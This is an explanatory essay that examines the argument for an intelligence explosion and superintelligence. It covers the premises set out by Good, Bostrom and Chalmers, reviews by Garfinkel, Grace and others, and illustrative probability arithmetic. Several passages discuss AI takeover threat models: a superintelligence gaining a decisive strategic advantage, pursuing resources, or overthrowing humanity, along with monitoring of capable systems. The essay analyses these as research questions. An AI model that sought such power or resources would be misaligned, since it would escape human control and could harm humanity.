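# How well the assumptions about superintelligence have been tested, and what is known of its limits

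## The argument for superintelligence and its premises

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people on virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. The main argument that somebody might build one dates from the 1960s. The argument is that if an AI system can do the work of an AI researcher, it can help build a better system, which can then help build one better still. For decades, mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed this argument. Leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, so whether its premises are true now matters in practice.

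### Good's argument and Bostrom's version

The standard statement of the argument comes from the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that such a machine would also surpass people at designing machines, so it could produce a successor better than itself. He thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that human intelligence could not keep up with. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

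Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He considered it "more probable than not" that one would appear within the twentieth century; organism.earth reproduces the line in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute the inference, which does not depend on when the machine appears.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the process repeats, with one system building a second and the second building a third. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this step implicit. Good does not say how large each improvement would be, how long each round would take, or why improvements would not get harder to find. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, recast the claim as a question about growth, asking what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its thinking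 in becoming a better mind. He called this an open problem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded the argument to the length of a book. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, has the explosion start from a modest system. It may be worse than people at most things, in the passage that Agar (2016) quotes in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, so long as it has a talent for coding and AI research, and in a short time it rises to "radical superintelligence". Bostrom wrote the speed of this rise as a ratio:

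rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If the AI supplies more and more of the effort while recalcitrance stays constant, improvement accelerates. Bostrom's formula does little more than organise the discussion, because he offered no measure of intelligence whose rate of change anyone could plot.

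Most of what Bostrom added to Good's argument concerns what happens after the first superintelligence appears. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other power on Earth could stop it from achieving its goals. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and Bostrom thought that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, separates the claims about how superintelligence might arise, how much power it might gain, and what it would want. Bostrom's critics and defenders often fail to distinguish the three.

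### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses a similar definition. Others use a stricter one. For Agar, an AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human performs.

Definitions of superintelligence differ more widely. Bostrom compared the machine with the best individual human minds, while Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind compare it with large, well-coordinated groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than such a group, and perhaps ten times faster, across virtually all domains. A machine could therefore meet Bostrom's definition and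 fall well short of DeepMind's. The DeepMind definition fixes the year of the technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to develop better AI, which then contributes more. The original idea was roughly a single program rewriting its own code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a system whose improvements increase its ability to improve further, rather than only raising its score at some task. The term is now used more loosely. Ord applies it even where people still do almost all of the work, and whether the AI edits its own files or helps build an entirely new system. In this looser sense, the process has already begun. Genewein and colleagues list automated searches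 over neural network designs and AI-assisted chip design among the weak self-improvement loops already running.

A self-rewriting program and a research organisation that increasingly uses AI to do its work are quite different things to study. The program can be tested in a laboratory by checking whether each revision outperforms the last. The organisation also has staff, budgets, queues for computing power and training runs that last for months. A program that stalls after a few revisions, or keeps improving on a toy problem, is therefore poor evidence of whether the organisation will stall or speed up.

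An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that recursive self-improvement produces. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several AI companies, count progress as an explosion when advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) include the outcome in their definition, which requires systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Progress could accelerate sharply but stop well short of that level. Recursive self-improvement can also occur without any explosion, if it only multiplies the speed of progress by a constant or if the gains dwindle.

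A software intelligence explosion is one that continues with computing hardware and human researchers held fixed. It gets most of the attention because a laboratory can put an improved program to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### The four premises

The **ability premise** is the claim that machines can exceed human intelligence across the board. In this form, no failure could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the right machine has not yet been built. A testable version would specify the tasks, the people the machine is compared with, the tools those people have, and preferably a method or a date. Success in a single field, such as superhuman play at Go, does not satisfy the premise. Evidence against it would be a broad class of tasks on which systems stay at the human level however much computing power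 they receive. Genewein and colleagues describe one candidate, which they call the abstraction barrier. Systems that learn mainly from human concepts may lack the ability to form new ones from raw data. They do not regard the barrier as established, and they suggest that training through interaction with the world might remove it.

The **feedback premise** is the claim that AI can speed up AI research enough to sustain acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that do research add to the effective number of researchers, and this larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

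That is a large number, but the word "enough" carries most of the difficulty. Acceleration lasts only while the gain from each round makes the next round quicker, and a test therefore has to measure two things at once: how much progress extra research effort buys, and how much extra effort that progress supplies. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could break the loop:

- diminishing returns, as researchers use up the easier ideas and duplicate one another's work
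- limits on computing power for experiments and on data for training
- research tasks that resist automation
- processes that simply take time, such as training runs of three months or more

They describe the evidence as uneven. The evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion but rests on limited data and stylised models. The evidence on computing power is mixed, the evidence on tasks that resist automation is indirect, and there is no direct evidence on processes that take time. Ord adds that many recent models track how efficiently AI systems run, so they describe a growing supply of labour of a given quality, and that there is still no model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

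The **headroom premise** is the claim that the limits on intelligence lie far above the human level. Judging how far requires a scale, and Genewein and colleagues use one from two of their co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It measures a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler tasks. An ideal agent that no real computer can run has the highest possible score. There is therefore room above any machine that people could build, but this does not show how much of that room is usable or how much of it would affect anything people care about. At noughts and crosses, for example, a competent adult already plays as well as a perfect player can. Making the premise testable would require asking, for each task that matters, how far the best possible performance exceeds the best human one.

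It is also unclear whether the limits at issue are those of a single system or a collective. Digital systems run faster on faster hardware, can be copied without loss and can share what each copy has learned, even if no single copy thinks better than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would together amount to a superintelligence. They judge a plateau near the human level unlikely, at least for collectives. The premise looks considerably safer as a claim about collectives than as one about the quality of an individual mind, and evidence for the first claim should not count as evidence for the second. Even a collective would have limits. Genewein and colleagues include a table of fundamental ones and insist that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

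The **power premise** is the claim that much greater intelligence gives much greater power to change the world. Bostrom illustrates it by comparing people with gorillas, but this is a single case, and people differ from gorillas in language, numbers and accumulated tools as well as in intelligence. A proper test would hold resources and access fixed, vary ability, and measure how much more the abler party achieves. The answer may depend on the kind of power, since outwitting a rival in a computer network is a different task from speeding up technology in general. Chan and colleagues, who regard an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, write that even generally superhuman systems might not accelerate technological progress much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulations need compliance.

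### Which conclusions need which premises

Different conclusions about superintelligence depend on different premises, so rejecting or establishing one premise does not settle the whole case. People often assume that rejecting one refutes the case, and sometimes that establishing one proves it.

| Conclusion | Premises it requires | Premises it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can surpass individual people on virtually all cognitive tasks | Ability | Feedback, power, and all but a little headroom |
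| Machines can surpass large groups of experts | Ability, headroom | Feedback, power |
| The transition to superintelligence can be sudden and driven by AI itself | Ability, headroom, feedback | Power |
| Superintelligence can transform the world or dominate it | Ability, headroom, power | Feedback |
| Superintelligence would be catastrophic because of what it wants | Ability, headroom, power, and a premise about goals | Feedback |

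The feedback premise is central to Good's argument, but only one of the four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe requires it. Developers could continue scaling, with more computing power, more data and larger models. They could find new algorithms that depart from the current way of building AI. Large numbers of AGI systems could form collectives, such as fully automated companies, that are more capable than any member. The fourth route, in which AI recursively improves AI, is the one that requires the feedback premise. If the premise is false, superintelligence might still arrive by the other routes, presumably over a longer period and with people doing or directing more of the work. The routes can also be combined, and a feedback loop too weak to produce an explosion could still speed up progress on the others.

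Conversely, an intelligence explosion can begin without the ability premise, because the systems that start it could be good at AI research and mediocre elsewhere. It needs both that premise and headroom to end in superintelligence.

All of these conclusions are about what can happen. Using them as forecasts also requires assuming that people will keep funding the work and choose not to stop it.

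The step from superintelligence to catastrophe requires a premise about goals. Bostrom supported it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and with the thesis that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek resources as a means to them. Agar grants that people could probably do little about a superintelligence that formed the goal of destroying humanity, but he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one, and he finds nothing in Bostrom's thought experiments to show that it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that every link between an advanced system and human extinction needs its own argument, and that evidence for one link does not support the others. The premise about goals has a large literature of its own, and the four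 premises about capability can be examined without it. Doubts about those four do not guarantee safety. Sienicki and Sienicki note that much more limited systems can create serious problems of control when people connect them to consequential decisions.

### What counts as a check

A published check is public work that states a premise precisely enough that it could be shown false, tests it, and is open to reply. Good's paper asserts the feedback premise without testing it, so it is not a check. Even careful private measurements by a company do not qualify, because outsiders cannot find the mistakes. The same standard applies to sceptics. The claim that intelligence will hit diminishing returns is as untested as the claim that it will explode until someone specifies how fast the returns diminish and tests that prediction.

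Several kinds of work can meet this standard, and they are useful for different things. Philosophical argument can expose a hidden assumption or show that a conclusion does not follow, and David Chalmers's formal version of Good's reasoning is useful for this. But it cannot establish how large an effect would be. A theorem permanently settles a question about the objects it defines, though people can still dispute whether real AI systems resemble those objects. Physics can set limits on speed, energy and memory that no ingenuity can overcome, but these limits may be too high to matter in practice.

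Growth models show the conditions under which progress would accelerate, given assumptions about research and its returns. The numbers must come from historical data, which makes the feedback premise harder to test. Genewein and colleagues point out that scaling is the only one of the four routes with a past record that can be used to fit a forecast; sustained recursive improvement has no precedent. Data from research done by people may also be a poor guide to progress once machines do the research.

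Experiments can isolate a cause by comparing a system that improves itself under controlled conditions with one that does not, but they are usually small and short. AI companies' records come from the actual process at full scale. However, Chan and colleagues stress that much of the data needed to judge an intelligence explosion exists only inside those companies, and that what they disclose voluntarily is incomplete and uneven. Performance tests measure what systems can do on set tasks. They bear most directly on the ability premise, though a high score does not always translate into useful work. Surveys of experts are the weakest evidence about the premises themselves because they record beliefs, but they can show which premise the experts disagree about.

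## How much of the argument has been examined, and why the gaps matter

Most people who have reviewed the case for superintelligence wanted to know whether it endangers humanity, so their reviews cover the premise about goals as well as those about capability. One reviewer gave a talk based on his own reading, another wrote down objections as they occurred to her, and a team in Switzerland and Germany searched academic databases and read 81 papers. All of them found less published support than the confidence of the debate suggests, but they disagree about what to conclude from that.

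### What the reviewers found

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) found very little writing on catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. It consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, with a handful of shorter pieces that expressed similar concerns. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the now-dominant method of training large neural networks on data. It relied on thought experiments and abstract concepts such as optimisation power, and Garfinkel was unsure how much weight such evidence could bear. He was speaking to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and were deciding how much of both to put into AI.

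Written criticism was just as scarce in 2018. Supporters had done little to check the argument, and although many AI researchers had dismissed it, hardly any had gone through it point by point. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a reply to the talk, complains, "We have no good critics." It mentions Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent machine learning researchers, as people who found the argument so obviously misguided that they saw no point in engaging with it.

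Garfinkel objected to the standard disaster story, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it and then receives a simple goal, such as making paperclips. He saw no good reason to expect so large a jump. He also pointed out that in machine learning, developers usually choose a goal or a way of giving feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as they apply it. He said he was not a technical researcher and that none of his objections was decisive. He was also judging only published arguments, and he knew that many people in the field had reasons they had never written down.

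*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a later, long interview on the same subject. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion of the interview, Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book very compelling, but still regarded AI safety as a high priority. These views are compatible, since an unfinished main argument can be a reason to do more work in a field.

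Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, lists gaps in the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She divides the argument into three claims: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She drew this outline largely from conversations, and she says that her list is not an exhaustive review of the literature and that some of the gaps may be fillable. The best feature of the list is its descriptions of what the world might look like if each gap mattered, which give readers something to check.

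One gap Grace identifies concerns the pressures that might make AI systems pursue goals single-mindedly, such as customer demand or the effects of training. Each pressure has a finite strength, and disaster would require a particular degree of single-mindedness. Nobody can tell whether the pressures will produce a disaster within a given time without investigating both. Grace suggests that, if this gap matters, most customers will want systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about in the world. That scenario has held up poorly. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that by late 2025 businesses were already trying to build agents that act in more autonomous, goal-directed ways.

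Another gap concerns Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People can omit a whole component when they write a list from memory, but systems that learn from many examples tend to make smaller errors. The analogy shows that the original argument concerns a different kind of error from the ones these systems tend to make, though it does not show that small errors about values would be harmless.

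Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made the most formal search. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI that mentioned existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or rogue or uncontrollable AI. They got 233 results, removed 45 duplicates, discarded papers that did not meet their criteria, and kept 81 peer-reviewed ones. At least two of them read each paper.

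They found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers linked the loss of control to machine consciousness or something similar, and tended to assume that machines would attain it. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. Almost no paper discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, training data, investment and politics. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who questioned whether the growth an intelligence explosion requires is plausible.

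The search terms partly explain this result. The search would have missed an economist's model of automated research or a physicist's calculation of the limits of computing unless it also mentioned catastrophe or extinction. It also left out books and forum posts, which dominate the debate according to an earlier review cited by Bareis and colleagues. They acknowledge that critics of the argument seem to publish outside the two databases. Their study is good evidence about peer-reviewed writing on AI catastrophe up to 2024, but it cannot show that nobody has tested the premises. Their criticism of claims about consciousness does not affect the four capability premises, since a machine could outperform people at every cognitive task without feeling anything.

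Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, is more hostile to the argument. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion in its subtitle. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), which announced an earlier version, describes a review of literature from computer science, economics and philosophy that identifies three fallacies:

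- the idea that a machine could have general intelligence akin to a person's
- the attribution of human-like goals and a drive for self-preservation to machines
- the assumption that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over resources and institutions

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because the power premise is only that a superintelligence would have much greater power, not unlimited power. The first objection matters less if superintelligence means outperforming people task by task, since that definition does not require general intelligence to be a single quantity.

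The people who have reviewed assumptions about AGI do not seem to have read much of one another's work. The Internet Governance Project called Mueller's paper the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind fears of AGI. Garfinkel had gone over many of those assumptions in 2018 and Grace in 2022, though neither claimed to be systematic. Bareis and colleagues looked for work comparable to their own and named only a 2024 study of how people who discuss AGI conceive of intelligence.

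### A comparison with the record

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis compared the argument with the record of AI systems from 2023 to November 2025 and reported "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion that Good described. In his account, every experiment designed to produce self-improvement yielded modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people rather than models conceived every major advance in design. Spending also kept rising, whereas he would expect each improvement to become cheaper if models were taking over the work.

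He is right that nobody had publicly demonstrated sustained, autonomous self-improvement. But he also lists recursive self-improvement itself as unobserved, which is wrong under the looser definition now in common use, because the weak loops that Genewein and colleagues listed already count. AI companies also keep much of the relevant data private, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence about what happens inside them.

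El Louadi's two charts do not settle the matter either. One shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated its "observed" line instead of measuring progress. He took the growth in computing power used for training and converted it into predicted performance with a scaling law, a formula that links computing power to prediction error. The line follows that formula whether or not AI has begun to speed up research, so it could not have revealed an acceleration.

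The other chart compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Research may well have become less productive, but yearly gains on MMLU must shrink anyway as scores approach the maximum of 100%, however fast the underlying systems improve.

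El Louadi argues that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical. The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising the absence would be if Good were right. For nearly all of those years no machine could do the work of an AI researcher, so no explosion was to be expected whether Good or the sceptics were right. Those years can therefore shift the odds between them only slightly. Years in which AI systems do a substantial part of research would be more informative, and El Louadi's record stops in November 2025.

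### Has anyone written about the limits of intelligence?

Researchers have written about the ultimate limits of intelligence, despite a claim in online discussion that nobody has. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and Genewein and colleagues' table of limits are two examples. In one of the papers that Bareis and colleagues collected, Manuel Alfonseca and his co-authors applied computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot compute, to the problem of containing a superintelligence. Thorstad's paper discusses limits on resources and hardware.

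The claim points to a real weakness, because these works answer different questions. Legg and Hutter's highest score belongs to an ideal agent that nobody could build. Alfonseca and his co-authors focused more on what the people guarding a superintelligence could know about it than on what it could do. People who make the claim often have another limit in mind. An agent that predicts the future must also predict its own later choices, and since no system can contain a perfect model of itself, its foresight must have some limit. Other agents of similar ability would make prediction harder still. This limit might matter well before any physical limit does, but the argument alone doesn't quantify it. None of these works estimates how far the best human performance could be exceeded at tasks that matter.

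### How one weak premise changes the conclusion

Some simple arithmetic shows why a single untested premise can matter so much. All the probabilities below are invented for the purpose.

Take the strongest conclusion, that AI drives its own sudden rise to superintelligence and then gains great power over the world. It requires all four premises: ability, feedback, headroom and power. Suppose that each has a probability of 0.8 and that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true says nothing about the others. The probability that all four are true is then

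0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Someone who finds every premise likely should still think the conclusion somewhat less likely than not. Now suppose that somebody tests one premise and its probability falls to 0.2:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.10

The conclusion becomes about four times less likely, although nothing has changed for the other three premises.

Independence is a strong assumption and probably wrong here. If the limits on intelligence were close to the human level, a feedback loop would soon run out of improvements to find, so the headroom and feedback premises tend to be true or false together. If physical experiments cannot go much faster, both the feedback premise and the power premise are weaker. Suppose that a common factor like these has a probability of one half of being favourable, and that each premise has a probability of 0.95 when it is favourable and 0.65 when it is not.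 The average for each premise is still 0.8, but the probability that all four are true rises from 0.41 under independence to about 0.50. Depending on how the premises are related, that probability could be as high as 0.80, if they can only fail together, or as low as 0.20, if no two ever fail at once, so the separate probabilities are not enough to determine it.

Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion, through scaling, new algorithms or collectives. Suppose one of these slower routes still succeeds with probability 0.5 when the feedback premise is false and the other three are true. If the premises are again independent, the results are as follows.

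| Invented probabilities | Sudden rise, then great power | Great power by any route |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises at 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Feedback lowered to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Ability lowered to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Doubt about feedback greatly weakens the forecast of a sudden rise but has much less effect on the broader forecast. Doubt about ability weakens both, because every route depends on ability. Grace's outline similarly includes alternatives. In its third part, AI could take control rapidly or gain power and resources gradually, and only one of these has to be true for the argument to work.

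Defenders of the case for superintelligence commonly object that multiplying probabilities like this is a "multiple-stage fallacy", because anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, and thirty to about 0.04. The usual mistakes are to forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have succeeded, to avoid probabilities close to 1 even when they are justified, and to leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome.

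A believer can also make a sceptic's claim look unlikely by splitting it into steps. The claim that superintelligence will never arrive requires all four of Genewein and colleagues' routes to fail. If each failure has a probability of 0.8 and the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.41. But if the sceptic splits the opposite claim, that superintelligence will arrive some day, into four independent steps at 0.8 each, its probability is also 0.41. These answers cannot both be right, because one of the two claims must be true and the probabilities add up to only 0.82. Anyone who splits up a claim should therefore split up its denial as well and check whether the two probabilities add up to 1.

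The objection does not justify extreme confidence. Kraus, in a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus finds that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to make a superintelligence share human interests, whether a hostile one would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. If the outcome depends on pessimistic answers to all three, each answer must have a probability of at least 99.5% to support Yudkowsky's figure. This holds however the answers are correlated, because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part.

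### Decisions that depend on particular premises

Each premise also matters on its own, because people have to make decisions that depend on some premises and hardly at all on others.

The amount of warning to expect depends mainly on whether the feedback premise is true. If it is false, AI will probably become more capable over years, causing visible trouble along the way. Kraus lists job losses, deepfake scams, autonomous weapons and bioterrorism among the disruptions that might alarm the public and prompt governments to act. A government that expects such warnings can reasonably wait for some of them. If AI can compress years of progress into months, waiting is a much worse plan, because institutions will still need their usual time to meet, draft and vote.

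Individuals face the same question. Garfinkel recalled a time when people concerned about AI debated whether to encourage students to start doctorates in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time they graduated. Another participant in the discussion did not remember anyone seriously suggesting this. If Garfinkel's memory is right, some people were making career choices based on a premise that nobody had tested.

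Much safety research also relies on gradual progress. Developers hope to test methods on today's systems, use those systems to help make the next ones safe, and repeat. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system too weak to kill everyone operates under different conditions from one that could, so methods that work on the weaker system may fail on the stronger one. Kraus replies that they do not make clear why they expect the two to differ so sharply. A sudden jump in ability would justify their expectation. Without one, each generation would be a fairly good guide to the next, and the step-by-step approach could keep working. The disagreement about safety methods is therefore partly about the speed of progress, so the returns on research effort are among the most useful things to measure.

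Feedback and power together determine whether a small lead becomes decisive. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would ordinarily have three months' more progress. If AI made its research twelve times faster (an invented figure) before the rival could catch up, the same three months would contain three years' worth. Whether the company, or its AI, could then dominate everyone else depends on the power premise. In the discussion that Garfinkel hosted, one questioner suggested that even a modest jump might be enough if the first truly general system appeared when all the others were narrow. Kraus thinks that a superintelligence might instead face billions of highly competent AI agents and billions of people, many with reasons to stop any single agent from taking over. A government has more reason to worry about who is a few months ahead if it believes the questioner than if it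 believes Kraus.

Garfinkel raised a related doubt about whether early work on AI can do any lasting good. People may be unable to steer a technology even if it will change the world. In his 2018 talk, he suggested that someone in England in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well could probably have done little with a foreseeable effect today. The comparison is a good one if AI develops gradually and in many places. But if the first very capable system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world, the people who shape it will have far more influence than any early industrialist had.

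### When people borrow their confidence

A large number of believers would be reassuring if each had examined the premises independently. Garfinkel thought that effective altruists often had not done so, and that they had shown "too much epistemic deference", meaning that they relied on the judgement of people they thought were better informed. They also often misread those people, many of whom were less certain and more optimistic than their followers supposed.

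Another participant in the same discussion gave examples from 2016 and 2017. People would interpret at length some brief, cryptic remark they had heard third-hand from a supposed authority. For a while, a rumour circulated that people at the AI company OpenAI expected advanced AI soon, though nobody seemed sure which people or how soon. The participant thought everyone would have spent their time better taking an online course in machine learning, although some deference to people with relevant expertise is sensible.

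If a hundred people believe in an intelligence explosion because they read the same book, their beliefs together provide roughly as much evidence as one argument. Any mistake in the book carries over to all hundred opinions, and counting believers will not reveal it. Doubters can have the same problem. Garfinkel noted that many of the AI researchers who found the argument implausible had met it only in abridged or summarised form. Their doubts carry some weight because they know more than most people about how AI systems work, but quickly dismissing a summary is not an independent check either.

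Garfinkel suggested a warning sign that he called justification drift. If a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons keep changing, the interest may not depend on the reasons. The sign is easy to misread, because people who find a better argument for a true conclusion also change their reasons. It helps to ask whether anyone became less confident when an old argument failed. Garfinkel believed that people had, on average, come to see sudden progress as less likely, but the participant who described the rumours thought that most people with considered views had barely moved. Both were relying on memories of different colleagues rather than survey data.

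### Is debate on forums a form of scrutiny?

One commenter objected to Garfinkel's suggestion that the classic arguments had gone unexamined. He said that members of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, had noticed many of the problems, and he linked to several of his own posts as evidence. Garfinkel agreed that critics such as Grace and the economist Robin Hanson had written good objections more than a decade earlier.

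Forum posts are public and open to reply, so an author may get a detailed objection within hours, rather than the months a journal would take. A search of academic databases misses these posts and replies. Neither a post nor a peer-reviewed paper counts as a published check if it tests no premise, and many peer-reviewed papers test none.

Good criticism on a forum can still go unheeded for years. Garfinkel credited a 2018 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued against a very sudden transition, with changing many minds, but he saw no clear reason why it couldn't have been written in the mid-2000s. The participant who disagreed with him about the shift in views described long-standing disagreements that nobody had managed to resolve, and people who had mostly stopped talking to those on the other side. Forums are good at producing objections, but nobody is obliged to collect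 them, decide which succeeded and revise the original argument. Reviews can do this if their writers read the forums.

### Acting on premises that nobody has tested

A premise can be true even if nobody has tested it. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but that reflects researchers' efforts and is very little evidence of how large the speedup is. Bareis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that catastrophic AI futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible. Their review shows that many papers argue badly for such futures, but people can argue badly for a true conclusion, and a review of arguments cannot replace evidence about AI.

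Sceptics often rely on untested premises too. El Louadi's case assumes that improvement, which has been smooth so far, will stay smooth once AI does most of the research. Mueller's assumes that institutions and physical resources will still constrain a much more intelligent rival. Both claims may be true, but like Bostrom's, they are predictions about conditions that have never existed, so they also need testing. In a review, Kraus finds the case for doom unproven but writes that "it's also far too early for skeptics to declare victory."

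Precaution may be justified before anyone has proof. The feedback premise is unusually hard to prove in time, because only an intelligence explosion would show conclusively that one can happen, and by then it might be too late to prepare. Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. If the loss is the whole of humanity's future, almost any probability above zero gives an enormous result, which would justify drastic action against every disaster that nobody can rule out. Precaution can also do harm. The Internet Governance Project warns that fear of AGI could lead to overregulation and concentrate control of the digital economy. Anyone considering a precaution therefore still has to judge how probable the disaster is and how likely the measure is to prevent it.

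Precautions are easiest to justify when they would be worth taking even if the premises were false. Kraus suggests tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories, and cheap language models that watch more capable systems for signs of malice. Better security would also stop human thieves and terrorists, so the case for it does not depend on any forecast of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong about the premises, the world would give up whatever benefits that research might have brought, so their proposal needs much stronger evidence than tighter security does.

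## Philosophical arguments about an intelligence explosion

Good made his case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote it with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the reasoning fails.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is his label for superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

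1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or reluctance. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows a much slower process than the word "explosion" suggests.

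Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his case doesn't depend on whether a simulated brain would have a mind, which some philosophers, such as John Searle, deny. He does this because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

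The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Developers can usually improve a machine learning system by changing the algorithm or training it for longer. But beyond a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy cleverer. Chalmers expects that simulated brains would at least help researchers find a method they could improve. The premise would fail if human intelligence were at the limit of what is possible or of what people can create, but he sees little reason to think that it is.

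For the third premise, suppose that people build a system more intelligent than themselves by some margin. That system can build a successor that is better by at least the same margin, and so can each successor, until the result is AI++. In the terms used here, Chalmers's first two premises make up the ability premise, and his third combines feedback with headroom.

### The proportionality thesis

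The chain continues only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, over perhaps a hundred rounds of design.

How far intelligence rises depends heavily on how large each gain is relative to the one before. Suppose that the first round raises intelligence by 10%. If every later round does the same, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th round. In Chalmers's own example of failure, the gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If each gain is 90% of the previous one, intelligence levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level. If each is 98% of the previous one, it levels off at about 130 times,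 which is beyond the hundredfold increase that Chalmers suggests as a possible mark of superintelligence. Reasoning about the concept of intelligence cannot determine this percentage.

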